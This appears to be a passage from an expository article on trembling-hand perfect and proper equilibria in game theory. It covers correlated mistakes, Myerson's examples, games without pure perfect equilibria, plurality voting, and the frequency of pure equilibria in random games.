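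| | Left, Front (no mistake) | Right, Front (one mistake) | Left, Back (one mistake) | Right, Back (two mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows give the row player a payoff of 1 if nobody makes a mistake, so Row 1/Left/Front and Row 2/Left/Front are both Nash equilibria. Neither row weakly dominates the other, because Row 1 is better after one mistake and Row 2 is better after two.

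Suppose that players 2 and 3 each make a mistake with probability 0.01, independently. Row 1 fails only if both do, so its expected payoff is 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999. Row 2 succeeds if neither does or both do, so its expected payoff is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. More generally, if the probabilities are x and y, Row 1's advantage is

(1 − xy) − [(1 − x)(1 − y) + xy] = x + y − 3xy,

which is positive whenever x and y are both below ⅔. In any substitute sequence for Row 2/Left/Front, x and y go to zero, so Row 2 eventually stops being a best reply. The profile is not perfect, even though it is a Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies.

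If the mistakes always coincide, the ranking reverses. With probability 0.99 neither player makes a mistake and with probability 0.01 both do, so Row 2 gives 1 for certain and Row 1 gives 0.99 on average. In general, Row 1's advantage equals the probability of exactly one mistake minus the probability of two. When mistakes are independent and have small probabilities, a double mistake is always much rarer than a single one, so Row 1 is better.

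The argument fails at the construction of the trembles. Row 2 is a best reply to some independent, fully mixed play. For example, if players 2 and 3 each make the wrong choice with probability 0.9, Row 2 has an expected payoff of 0.82 and Row 1 only 0.19. To use this mixture in the trembles, player 1 would have to believe that with probability 1 − 1/k both opponents play as intended, and with probability 1/k both play the mixture. That belief is correlated, because one opponent's mistake makes the other's more likely. If each opponent instead switches to the mixture independently, most mistakes involve only one opponent, and Row 1 is better.

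The other half of the proof still works with more players. The m columns become all the combinations of the opponents' actions, and the weights q become a probability distribution over those combinations, in which the opponents' actions need not be independent. As van Damme states the result, a strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some fully mixed *correlated* strategy of the opponents. So if each player could hold any such belief about the others, Nash equilibria without weakly dominated strategies would pass the test with any number of players.

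Selten's definition also restricts these beliefs by requiring all players to expect the same trembles. Van Damme points out that describing beliefs by a single profile implicitly assumes that any two players agree about a third player's behavior. This requirement can eliminate an equilibrium even when the independence of trembles is not at issue.

Suppose player 3 can play Left, Centre or Right, is indifferent among them and intends to play Centre. Players 1 and 2 can each pass, which pays 0, or bet on player 3's action. Both bets pay 0 if player 3 plays Centre. Player 1's bet pays 2 on Left and −1 on Right, and player 2's bet pays −1 on Left and 2 on Right. Neither bet affects anyone else's payoff.

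The profile in which players 1 and 2 pass and player 3 plays Centre is a Nash equilibrium, and none of its strategies is weakly dominated. But passing is a best reply for player 1 only if Right is at least twice as likely as Left, and for player 2 only if Left is at least twice as likely as Right. These conditions cannot both hold in a substitute sequence, because Left and Right both have positive probability there. The profile is therefore not perfect, although each player could justify passing by a different belief about player 3's mistakes.

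### Whether mistakes should be independent

Selten's assumption that players tremble independently is reasonable if a tremble is literally a slip of the hand and the players sit in separate rooms. It is harder to defend if the trembles represent player 1's doubts about what the others will do.

Hillas and Kohlberg describe an older dispute about what players may believe before anyone has proposed an equilibrium. Robert Aumann argued that a player may well expect two opponents' choices to be correlated, for instance because the opponents might have attended the same school and have similar dispositions. Douglas Bernheim replied that a school could matter only if it taught something beyond the game, and that a theory of rational play should not depend on such things.

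Hillas and Kohlberg think this reply misses the case where a player is uncertain how people behave. In their example, players 1 and 2 each choose a cautious or an ambitious action. They get 9 each if both are ambitious and 8 each if both are cautious. If they choose differently, the ambitious player gets 0 and the cautious one gets 7. Player 3 gains by correctly guessing which of the two equilibria they will play. Even if players 1 and 2 choose independently, player 3 may not know whether people tend to play safe. Learning that player 1 was cautious would then lead player 3 to think it more likely that player 2 was too. Requiring player 3 to treat their choices as independent amounts to assuming that player 3 already knows how people behave.

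This argument is persuasive, but it does not by itself justify Row 2. Player 1 must think a double mistake at least as likely as a single one, and mild correlation is not enough for that. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that players 2 and 3 received the same misleading instructions, which would lead each, independently, to choose wrongly with probability 0.9. The probability of two mistakes is then 0.0081 and that of exactly one is 0.0018, so Row 2 is better. If the probability of choosing wrongly were only 0.5, a single mistake would be twice as likely as a double one, and Row 1 would be better despite the correlation.

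Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, cites Ken Binmore among the critics of independent trembles and observes that correlated trembles arise naturally when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose that an event with probability 0.01 would make Right and Back the better actions, and that players 2 and 3 would see it but player 1 would not. Players 2 and 3 would then switch together, so player 1 should choose Row 2. If independent events affected the two players, Row 1 would be better, by 0.9999 to 0.9802 as before.

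*On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg, 1988) studies games that differ slightly from the one the analyst has written down. Van Damme reports that correlated private information about payoffs can justify more equilibria than independent information can, and that it can justify every pure Nash equilibrium if one player may know more about another's payoffs than that player does. He concludes that nobody can tell which equilibria are self-enforcing in an incomplete model without knowing what the model leaves out.

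Correlated mistakes also fit naturally into correlated equilibrium, Aumann's generalisation of Nash equilibrium. A mediator draws an action profile at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Huang, Kline and Man (2025) let the mediator make the mistakes, so one mistake can send several players the wrong recommendation. They prove that every perfect equilibrium is a correlated perfect equilibrium, and that no correlated perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy.

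Row 2/Left/Front passes it too. Suppose the mediator recommends Row 2/Right/Back with probability 3ε, each of the other six unintended profiles with probability ε, and Row 2/Left/Front otherwise. The probability that player 1 is told "Row 2" while players 2 and 3 both get wrong recommendations is 3ε, and the probability that player 1 is told "Row 2" while exactly one of them does is 2ε, so obeying is optimal for player 1. Players 2 and 3 obey when told Left and Front because those actions are strictly dominant.

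Here too, the result depends on how likely the correlated mistakes are, not only on whether they are allowed. As Huang and colleagues explain, Myerson allowed correlated mistakes in 1986 but required mistakes by a larger group of players to be infinitely less likely than mistakes by a smaller one. Under that rule, Row 1 is again better. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens objected in 1996 that players in Myerson's version could hold beliefs inconsistent with their own information, and returned to independent mistakes.

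### Myerson's objection

Even with two players, where the independence of opponents' trembles does not matter, the freedom to choose trembles can make a poor equilibrium perfect. The following game comes from Myerson's 1978 paper, and Dán (2025) sets it as an exercise in *Computational Game Theory*. Both players always get the same payoff, so each cell shows it once.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
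| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Bottom** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without Bottom and Right, this is the two-by-two game that Nash called an example of instability. In that smaller game, Top weakly dominates Middle and Left weakly dominates Centre, so Top/Left is the only perfect equilibrium. Adding Bottom and Right makes Middle/Centre perfect, even though Middle weakly dominates Bottom and Centre weakly dominates Right.

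Suppose the column player intends Centre and plays Left and Right by mistake with probability ε each. The row player expects

- from Top: ε × 1 + (1 − 2ε) × 0 + ε × (−9) = −8ε
- from Middle: ε × 0 + (1 − 2ε) × 0 + ε × (−7) = −7ε
- from Bottom: ε × (−9) + (1 − 2ε) × (−7) + ε × (−7) = −7 − 2ε.

Middle is the row player's best reply. The table is symmetric, so Centre is the column player's best reply when the row player trembles in the same way. As ε goes to zero, these profiles converge to Middle/Centre, which is therefore perfect.

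Anagnostides and colleagues describe the added actions as strictly dominated. With these payoffs they are only weakly dominated, because Middle and Bottom both yield −7 against Right. Lowering the bottom-right payoff to −8 makes the dominance strict without affecting the comparison of Top with Middle. The objection therefore holds for strictly dominated actions too: adding actions that no rational player would choose can make an imperfect equilibrium perfect.

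The trembles that support Middle/Centre are odd. If x is the probability of Left and z that of Right, Top's expected payoff exceeds Middle's by x − 2z, so Middle is a best reply only if Right is at least half as likely as Left. But when the row player plays Middle, choosing Left by mistake leaves the column player's payoff unchanged, while choosing Right lowers it by 7.

### Proper equilibrium

Myerson's answer was to link the probability of a mistake to its cost. Van Damme gives the reasoning: players try harder to avoid costlier mistakes, and so make them much less often. For ε between 0 and 1, a fully mixed profile s is ε-proper if

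uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ) implies sᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ ε · sᵢ(bᵢ), for every player i and all pure strategies aᵢ and bᵢ.

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. In an ε-proper profile, each inferior action is at most ε times as likely as any better one, even if the better one is also inferior, which ε-perfection does not require. Since no probability exceeds 1, each inferior action has probability at most ε, so every ε-proper profile is ε-perfect and every proper equilibrium is perfect.

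Middle/Centre is not proper. Suppose some ε-proper profiles converged to it as ε went to zero. Close to the limit, the row player plays Middle almost all the time, so Left pays the column player about 0 and Right about −7. Right must then be at most ε times as likely as Left, or z ≤ εx. Top's advantage over Middle is therefore

x − 2z ≥ x(1 − 2ε),

which is positive once ε is below ½. Middle is now inferior to Top, so its probability can be at most ε. But it was supposed to converge to 1, which is a contradiction.

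Top/Left is proper. If each player's probabilities for the three actions, in the order of the table, are proportional to 1, ε and ε², then for small ε the expected payoffs are about 1 for Top, 0 for Middle and −9 for Bottom. The probabilities therefore fall with the payoffs, as the definition requires. Bottom/Right is a Nash equilibrium, but it uses weakly dominated strategies, so it is not perfect. The game thus has a Nash equilibrium that is not perfect and a perfect equilibrium that is not proper.

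Myerson showed that every finite game has a proper equilibrium. A later construction by Kohlberg and Mertens, which Anagnostides and colleagues describe, shows why. Each player ranks their m actions and plays them with probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε², …, εᵐ⁻¹ in that order. Players may also randomise over rankings. The rankings are the pure strategies of a finite game, so this game has a Nash equilibrium. An optimal ranking puts better actions ahead of worse ones, so the equilibrium is an ε-proper profile of the original game. Letting ε go to zero along a convergent subsequence gives a proper equilibrium.

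Myerson had used the name before this definition, in a 1974 student paper later published as *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium* (1996), for a concept similar to Selten's that he had developed independently.

Proper equilibrium does not fully answer the objection about irrelevant actions. Take a game in which the row player has only Top and Middle:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
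| **Top** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top is strictly dominant, and Left weakly dominates Right, so Top/Left is the only perfect equilibrium and the only proper one. This changes if we add a row, Bottom, that gives the row player ½ in both columns and gives the column player 0 at Left and 1 at Right. Top strictly dominates Bottom, but Bottom is a less harmful mistake than Middle, so it must be far more likely than Middle in an ε-proper profile. The column player should therefore choose Right, and Top/Right becomes the only proper equilibrium. The result would be the same if Bottom gave the row player only 0.01, although it is hard to believe that such a small difference in payoff would make one mistake vastly more likely than another.

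Properness is a stronger requirement than perfection, and a game can have pure perfect equilibria but no pure proper one. An example is a variant of matching pennies in which the row player hides a coin, heads or tails up, and the column player either guesses which side is up, winning the coin if correct, or takes it without guessing. Games in which all players get the same payoff always have a pure proper equilibrium.

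| | Guess heads | Guess tails | Take |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Heads/Take and Tails/Take are both Nash equilibria without weakly dominated strategies, so both are perfect. Heads, for example, is a best reply if the column player is more likely to guess tails by mistake than heads.

Suppose the row player chooses heads with probability above ½ in an ε-proper profile. Guessing tails is then a worse mistake for the column player than guessing heads, so it must be much less likely. The row player therefore does better by hiding the coin as tails, so the probability of heads can be at most ε, which is a contradiction for ε below ½. The same argument excludes a probability below ½. In the only proper equilibrium, the row player chooses heads and tails with equal probability, and the column player takes the coin.

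## Finite games that have no pure perfect equilibrium

Not every finite game has a perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, since matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) finds the payoffs of matching pennies in a model of party primaries, so voters in that model may have no pure equilibrium either.

That failure does not depend on trembles. Less obviously, a game can have a pure Nash equilibrium but no pure perfect one. Two small variations on matching pennies show why.

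### Matching pennies with an option to decline

Suppose each player in matching pennies may also decline to show a coin. If both decline, both get 0. If only one declines, that player pays a fine of 1 to the bank and the other gets 0.

| | Heads | Tails | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **Decline** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

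The game has nine pure profiles. In the four where both players show a coin, the loser would gain 2 by turning the coin over. In the four where only one player declines, that player gets −1 and would get 1 by showing the winning side. In the remaining profile, Decline/Decline, both players get 0. A player who shows a coin while the other declines also gets 0, so neither player can gain by deviating. Decline/Decline is therefore the game's only pure Nash equilibrium.

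Declining is weakly dominated for both players. Against Heads, Tails and Decline, the row player gets −1, −1 and 0 from declining, but 1, −1 and 0 from showing heads, and −1, 1 and 0 from showing tails. Declining is weakly dominated for the column player for the same reason. Both players decline in the game's only pure Nash equilibrium. Since no perfect equilibrium contains a weakly dominated strategy, the game has no pure perfect equilibrium.

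To find the perfect equilibrium, suppose the opponent shows heads with probability h and tails with probability t, and otherwise declines. The row player expects

- from Heads: h − t
- from Tails: t − h
- from Decline: −(h + t).

Heads is better than Decline by 2h, and Tails is better than Decline by 2t, so Decline is a best reply only if h and t are both zero. The same holds for the column player. So if one player declines with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium, the other must decline for certain, and then the first must as well. The only other Nash equilibrium is the one from ordinary matching pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Selten's theorem guarantees a perfect equilibrium, and Decline/Decline is not perfect, so the mixed equilibrium must be.

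Both equilibria give each player an expected payoff of 0, so the players lose nothing by playing the perfect one, but they do have to randomise. No recommendation of pure strategies in this game is robust to mistakes.

This game is convenient because it is symmetric, but a smaller example also works. In the next game, the row player has two actions and the column player has three.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
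|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Top/Left is the only pure Nash equilibrium, and Centre weakly dominates Left. If the column player moves to Centre, the row player prefers Bottom. The column player then prefers Right, the row player goes back to Top, and the column player returns to Centre or Left.

Every two-by-two game with a pure Nash equilibrium also has a pure perfect equilibrium. In two-player games, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. If neither player has a weakly dominated action, every pure Nash equilibrium is therefore perfect. If one player has a weakly dominated action, that player's other action is a best reply to everything. The opponent can choose a best reply to that other action, breaking any tie in favor of the reply with the higher payoff against the dominated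 action. These two choices form a pure Nash equilibrium in which neither strategy is weakly dominated, so it is perfect.

The same pattern can occur in a game with infinitely many actions. When each player chooses from a continuous range, a classic theorem guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium if payoffs vary continuously and no player's payoff falls and then rises again as that player's own choice increases. The first example in *On the existence of pure-strategy perfect equilibrium in discontinuous games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2010) meets these conditions but has no pure perfect equilibrium.

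Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. In every pure Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses ½, and player 1 chooses either ¾ or a number no greater than ⅛. Player 1 gets 0 from any choice against ½, so all of these numbers are best responses. But ½ weakly dominates every number up to ⅛, and 1 weakly dominates ¾. Nearby numbers are also weakly dominated, so no equilibrium with small trembles is close to any of these equilibria.

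If player 1 moves to ½, player 2's best reply is 0. Player 1's best reply to 0 is 1, player 2's best reply to 1 is also 1, and player 1's best reply to 1 is ½ again. As with the option to decline, the only stable pure choices depend on complete confidence in the other player, and the better choices lead into a cycle.

### Three players and no weakly dominated strategies

In a two-player game, a pure Nash equilibrium fails to be perfect only if it contains a weakly dominated strategy. A three-player game can lack a pure perfect equilibrium even when it has several pure Nash equilibria and none of them contains a weakly dominated strategy.

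In a simple game of this kind, player 3 gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, but their coins affect their payoffs only if player 3 chooses Right by mistake. When player 3 chooses Left, any pair of coins is part of a Nash equilibrium. Trembles make Right possible, and players 1 and 2 then have opposite interests.

In this version, if player 3 plays Right, players 1 and 2 can take turns making profitable moves forever. This cycle might seem to explain the result. Milchtaich calls a game acyclic if every sequence of profitable moves by single players ends at an equilibrium. Acyclic games always have a pure Nash equilibrium, which raises the question of whether they always have a pure perfect one.

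Splitting Right into two actions removes the cycle without changing the result. Player 3 now gets 1 from L and 0 from R1 or R2. Player 1 gets 1 if player 3 chooses R2 and the coins match, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 if player 3 chooses R1 and the coins differ, and 0 otherwise. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | L | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins match** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
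| **Coins differ** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

L is strictly dominant for player 3, so every Nash equilibrium has player 3 choosing L. Players 1 and 2 then get 0 whatever they do, so each of their four pairs of coin choices, combined with L, is a pure Nash equilibrium.

None of the four contains a weakly dominated strategy. If player 3 chooses R2, player 1 does better by showing the same side as player 2. If player 3 chooses R1, player 2 does better by showing the opposite side from player 1. So for both players, each side is strictly better than the other in some case, and neither side weakly dominates the other. A mixture of the two doesn't weakly dominate either side, because a mixture of two actions weakly dominates one of them only if the other action does.

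Every sequence of profitable moves also ends within two steps. Nobody can gain at L. At R2, player 1 can gain by matching player 2's coin, but player 2 gets 0 either way and has no reason to respond. At R1, player 2 can gain by showing the opposite side, and player 1 has no reason to respond. Player 3 can gain by moving from R1 or R2 to L.

Now suppose that player 3 chooses R1 by mistake with probability r₁ and R2 with probability r₂, both positive. Players 1 and 2 show heads with probabilities p and q. Their expected payoffs are

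- for player 1: r₂q from heads and r₂(1 − q) from tails
- for player 2: r₁(1 − p) from heads and r₁p from tails.

Player 1 prefers heads when q is above ½, and player 2 prefers heads when p is below ½. The sizes of r₁ and r₂ do not affect either preference, so any trembles by player 3 make players 1 and 2 play matching pennies.

The equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 both show heads is not perfect. In a substitute sequence, p, the probability that player 1 shows heads, would have to approach 1. Once p is above ½, player 2's only best reply is tails, so the sequence cannot exist. The equilibrium in which player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails also fails, because q, the probability that player 2 shows heads, would have to approach 0, and player 1 would then prefer tails. The other two equilibria fail in the same way, with heads and tails swapped. In the only perfect equilibrium, player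 3 chooses L, and players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails with equal probability.

No single column of the table shows the conflict between players 1 and 2, because only player 1 cares about the coins at R2 and only player 2 cares about them at R1. The conflict appears when mistakes combine the two columns into one expected payoff for each player. Knowing which moves are profitable in the original game is therefore not enough to tell what happens when players tremble.

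The sizes of the gains matter as well. In a potential game, a single function on profiles changes by exactly the deviating player's gain or loss, and Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that every finite potential game has a pure perfect equilibrium. The three-player game has no such function. If player 3 stays at R2, player 1 starts at heads and player 2 starts at tails, four moves lead back to the starting profile: player 1 switches to tails, player 2 to heads, player 1 back to heads and player 2 back to tails. Player 1 gains 1 on each move and player 2 neither gains nor loses, so the function would have to rise by 2 in total and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

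As with Row 2 in the previous section, the result depends on players making mistakes independently. If player 1 tended to slip to tails when player 3 slipped to R1, player 2 could have a reason to show heads alongside player 1, and a pure equilibrium could survive.

### Exact ties

All these counterexamples contain exact payoff ties. Without ties, every pure Nash equilibrium is strict and therefore perfect. In a finite game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero. Such a game may have no pure Nash equilibrium, but if it has one, that equilibrium is almost certainly perfect.

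Small changes to the payoffs can remove the counterexamples, as in the game with Down/Right. If both players get 0.01 instead of 0 when they both decline, Decline/Decline becomes strict and perfect. If they get −0.01, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. In the three-player game, paying players 1 and 2 an extra 0.001 each for showing heads when player 3 chooses L makes heads/heads/L strict.

This limits what the counterexamples show about games with arbitrary payoffs, but some ties follow from the rules of a game and remain when the players' preferences change slightly. Elections are a clear case, since one ballot usually doesn't change who wins.

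*Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) studies games in which players have private information, and looks for monotone equilibria, in which a player with a higher signal never takes a lower action. One of its examples has a monotone equilibrium only because two opposing effects on a player's incentives cancel exactly. The game also has a perfect equilibrium, but none that is monotone, because small trembles upset the balance and would require players with higher signals to take lower actions.

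### Plurality voting

In a plurality election, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If at least three people vote, everyone voting for the same candidate is a Nash equilibrium even if everyone dislikes that candidate, because no single voter can change the result. Trembles give each voter a small chance of changing the result, so they should help rule out such equilibria.

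In *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues (2016) test this idea in elections where a random draw breaks ties. Suppose three voters all get 1 if candidate a wins and 0 if b wins, but all intend to vote for b. If each slips with probability ε, any two of them split their votes with probability 2ε(1 − ε). When they do, the third voter gets 1 instead of 0 by switching to a. Otherwise the switch makes no difference, so unanimous support for b is not an equilibrium with trembles.

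Under their definition, a voter choosing among m candidates casts the intended ballot with probability 1 − (m − 1)ε and each other ballot with probability ε. A profile of intended ballots is an equilibrium if each ballot is a best reply for every sufficiently small ε. Every such profile is perfect in Selten's sense, but some pure perfect equilibria do not qualify. The same is true of the equal trembles of Harsanyi and Selten.

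Obraztsova and colleagues describe an election with nine voters and six candidates that has no equilibrium of the kind they study. Each voter gets 100 if their favourite candidate wins, and 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 if one of the others wins, in order of preference.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Six | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| One | b, c, d, a, e, f |
| One | f, e, a, d, c, b |
| One | c, b, d, e, f, a |

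The paper reports that an extensive case analysis excludes every profile. Part of the difficulty is a cycle between the voter who likes c best and the voter who likes f best. Suppose the six voters in the first row vote for a and the voter in the second row votes for b.

If the f supporter votes for a and the c supporter for b, a wins 7 to 2. The other eight ballots are seven for a and one for b, so the c supporter's ballot can matter only if at least three of the a voters slip. There are 35 ways to choose three of them and 125 combinations of candidates they may slip to, all equally likely. A ballot for b gains 2 over a ballot for c in the 455 cases where at least two of the three slip to b. A ballot for c gains 49.5 over a ballot for b in the 35 cases where all three slip to c, because it turns a win for a into a tie between a and c. The gains total 910 for b and 1,732.5 for c, so the c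 supporter switches to c.

With b and c now on one vote each, the f supporter has less need to protect a and switches to f for a small chance of getting 100. That leaves a with six votes. The c supporter then returns to b, because b could tie with a after two slips from a to b, while c would need three slips, which are far less likely when ε is small. Two slips by other voters could now produce a tie between a and b, so the f supporter, who ranks b last, goes back to a. This restores the 7 to 2 profile, and the cycle starts again.

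But the 7 to 2 profile is a pure perfect equilibrium of the election under Selten's definition. Suppose that each person who intends to vote for a slips to b with probability ε, and that every other slip has probability ε⁴. Each of the seven a voters faces six other intended votes for a and two for b. The most likely event in which their own ballot matters is that two of those six slip to b, leaving a 4 to 4 tie. All seven prefer a to b, so they vote for a.

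Each of the two b voters faces seven votes for a and one for b. The most likely decisive event is that three a voters slip to b, which again leaves a 4 to 4 tie. Both b voters prefer b to a, so they vote for b. Events in which slips help another candidate have probability of order ε⁴ or less, which is negligible beside ε² and ε³ when ε is small. Each intended ballot is therefore the only best reply for small ε, so the profile is perfect.

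This election shows that requiring equal slips can remove every pure equilibrium when unequal slips would leave at least one. It is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that a game with a pure Nash equilibrium has a pure perfect one. Which assumption is more reasonable depends on what causes the mistakes. Obraztsova and colleagues mention confusing ballot papers and counting errors. On a confusing ballot, most mistakes could easily go to one neighbouring name, in which case equal slips would describe them poorly.

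Even with equal slips, elections without an equilibrium seem to be unusual. The paper proves that, barring certain exact coincidences in the voters' payoffs, an equilibrium exists whenever there are two candidates such that a strict majority prefers the first and at least three voters prefer the second. In this equilibrium, everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer. In the nine-voter example, no pair of candidates has more than two voters in the minority.

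The number three matters because each of the second candidate's supporters then sees at least two other votes for that candidate, so fewer slips are needed to make the second candidate competitive than to make a candidate with no votes competitive. With only two supporters, as in the 7 to 2 profile, both candidates can need the same number of slips, so a voter may prefer to vote for a favourite who has no votes.

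In large elections, some pair of candidates almost always meets this condition. The same theorem shows how little the refinement can exclude, since nearly any candidate who would beat some other candidate in a two-way vote can win in one of these equilibria.

Obraztsova and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide from the voters' payoffs whether a given candidate is among the winners in some equilibrium of the election. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem efficiently in all cases. A single voter can still compute a best reply to the others' intended ballots in polynomial time, again apart from exact coincidences in payoffs. The paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can decide if an election has any equilibrium of this kind. Both problems concern equal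 slips, so the hardness result does not settle either one for Selten's definition.

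## Classes of games that always have a pure perfect equilibrium

In games without payoff ties, every pure Nash equilibrium is strict and therefore perfect. With ties, a pure Nash equilibrium may not be perfect, but potential games still always have a pure equilibrium that is. So do supermodular games, in which higher actions by others make a player's own higher actions more attractive. A separate argument proves the same for two-player games in which best-reply moves cannot cycle.

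### Strict equilibria

Let a be a strict equilibrium of a finite game. Let g be the smallest loss any player suffers by deviating alone from a to another pure strategy, and let D be the largest difference between two payoffs of the same player. There are finitely many such deviations and each causes a loss, so g is positive.

Now let the other players tremble, and let d be the probability that at least one of player i's opponents departs from a. If none of them does, moving away from aᵢ costs player i at least g. If one does, the move gains at most D. Player i's expected gain is therefore at most

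d · D − (1 − d) · g,

which is negative whenever d is below g/(g + D). Along any sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to a, d goes to zero for every player, so from some point on each aᵢ is player i's only best reply. Dropping the earlier members leaves a substitute sequence for a, which is therefore perfect.

The bound is conservative because it uses the largest conceivable gain. In the version of the two-by-two game that has a payoff of 2.01 at Down/Right, g is 0.01 and D is 2.01, so the bound guarantees Down only while the probability of Left is below about 0.5 per cent, half the exact threshold.

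If no player ever gets the same payoff from two different actions when the other players' actions are held fixed, the game has a pure perfect equilibrium exactly when it has a pure Nash equilibrium.

### How often a random game has one

Suppose that every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. In a two-by-two game, a cell is an equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the higher of the two in its column and the column player's payoff is the higher of the two in its row. Each of these has probability ½, so the cell is an equilibrium with probability ¼. Two cells in the same row or column cannot both be equilibria. Two diagonally opposite cells can, with probability 1/16. Adding the four cells and subtracting the two diagonals, which the sum counts twice, gives

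4 × ¼ − 2 × 1/16 = 7/8.

Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, credits Goldberg, Goldman and Newman with the formula for larger tables. With m₁ rows and m₂ columns, the probability of at least one pure equilibrium is

Σₜ (−1)ᵗ⁺¹ · C(m₁, t) · C(m₂, t) · t! / (m₁m₂)ᵗ,

where t runs from 1 to the smaller of m₁ and m₂, and C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from m. The product C(m₁, t) · C(m₂, t) · t! counts the ways to place t equilibria so that no two share a row or column, and 1/(m₁m₂)ᵗ is the probability that all t of those cells are equilibria. The formula gives 79 per cent for a three-by-three game and 67 per cent for a ten-by-ten game. As the table grows, the t-th term approaches 1/t! in size, and the sum approaches 1 − 1/2! + 1/3! − … = 1 − 1/e, which is the 63 per cent given earlier for large games. Dresher proved that the limit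 is the same for any number of players, provided that at least two of them have more and more strategies.

Later authors obtained the same limit by increasing the number of players while keeping the number of actions fixed. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) describe this work in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* and report that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. A large random game therefore has one pure equilibrium on average, but about 37 per cent of such games have none. Because these games have no ties, the same figures apply to pure perfect equilibria.

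The 63 per cent figure applies only when the players' interests are unrelated. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the probability of a pure equilibrium is m₁! · m₂!/(m₁ + m₂ − 1)!, which is ⅔ for a two-by-two table but only about 1 in 9,200 for a ten-by-ten one. Amiet and colleagues describe a result by Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini that connects the two cases. As the game grows, pure equilibria disappear if the players' payoffs at each profile are negatively correlated, and their number grows without limit if the payoffs are positively correlated. Symmetry also raises the probability a little. For large random two-player games that look the same from both sides, William Stanford found a limit of 1 − e⁻¹·⁵, or about 78 per cent, in *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*.

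Almost every random game with many players can be given a pure perfect equilibrium by a tiny change in payoffs. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, consider profiles from which no player can gain more than ε by moving alone. They prove that, for any positive ε, the probability that such a profile exists tends to 1 as the number of players grows, even if each player has only two actions. This is because a random game with n players has, on average, n + 1 profiles in which all players choose a best reply, except possibly one who chooses the second-best action, and each of these profiles has some fixed chance that the shortfall is below ε. Raising every player's payoff at such a profile by 2ε makes it a strict equilibrium, and therefore a perfect one. Pradelski and Tarbush note, however, that for any fixed ε one can construct games of any size that have no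 pure ε-equilibrium.

### Ties by chance and ties by rule

Ties change these counts completely. Amiet and colleagues let N players choose between two actions each and draw the payoffs from a distribution in which two independent draws coincide with probability α. A player at a given profile strictly prefers the other action with probability (1 − α)/2. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium with probability ((1 + α)/2)ᴺ and a strict one with probability ((1 − α)/2)ᴺ. There are 2ᴺ profiles, so the expected numbers are

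(1 + α)ᴺ pure Nash equilibria and (1 − α)ᴺ strict ones.

If every payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability, α is ½. Games with ten players then have about 58 pure Nash equilibria on average, but only about one in a thousand is expected to have a strict one. The paper also proves that in large games the actual number of pure equilibria stays close to (1 + α)ᴺ, while the number of strict ones falls to zero. Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) likewise found, in *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n-person games*, that the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches 1 when best replies may tie and all patterns of best replies are equally likely. These results concern Nash equilibria and do not establish how many of the 58 are perfect.

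In many games of practical interest, such as elections, ties come from the rules, and the payoffs are nothing like independent draws. In a game with a tree, two strategies that differ only at a decision that play never reaches must give the same payoff. In the entry game, for example, the incumbent's two plans tie when the entrant stays out, whatever the incumbent's payoff from that outcome.

Congestion games are a third case. Each player chooses from a set of shared resources, such as roads, and the delay on a road depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. The drivers are in equilibrium when two take one road and one takes the other. Each of the two who share a road has a delay of 2 and would still have a delay of 2 after switching, so none of the game's six pure equilibria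 is strict. The tie remains under any delay function that increases with traffic, as long as the roads are identical.

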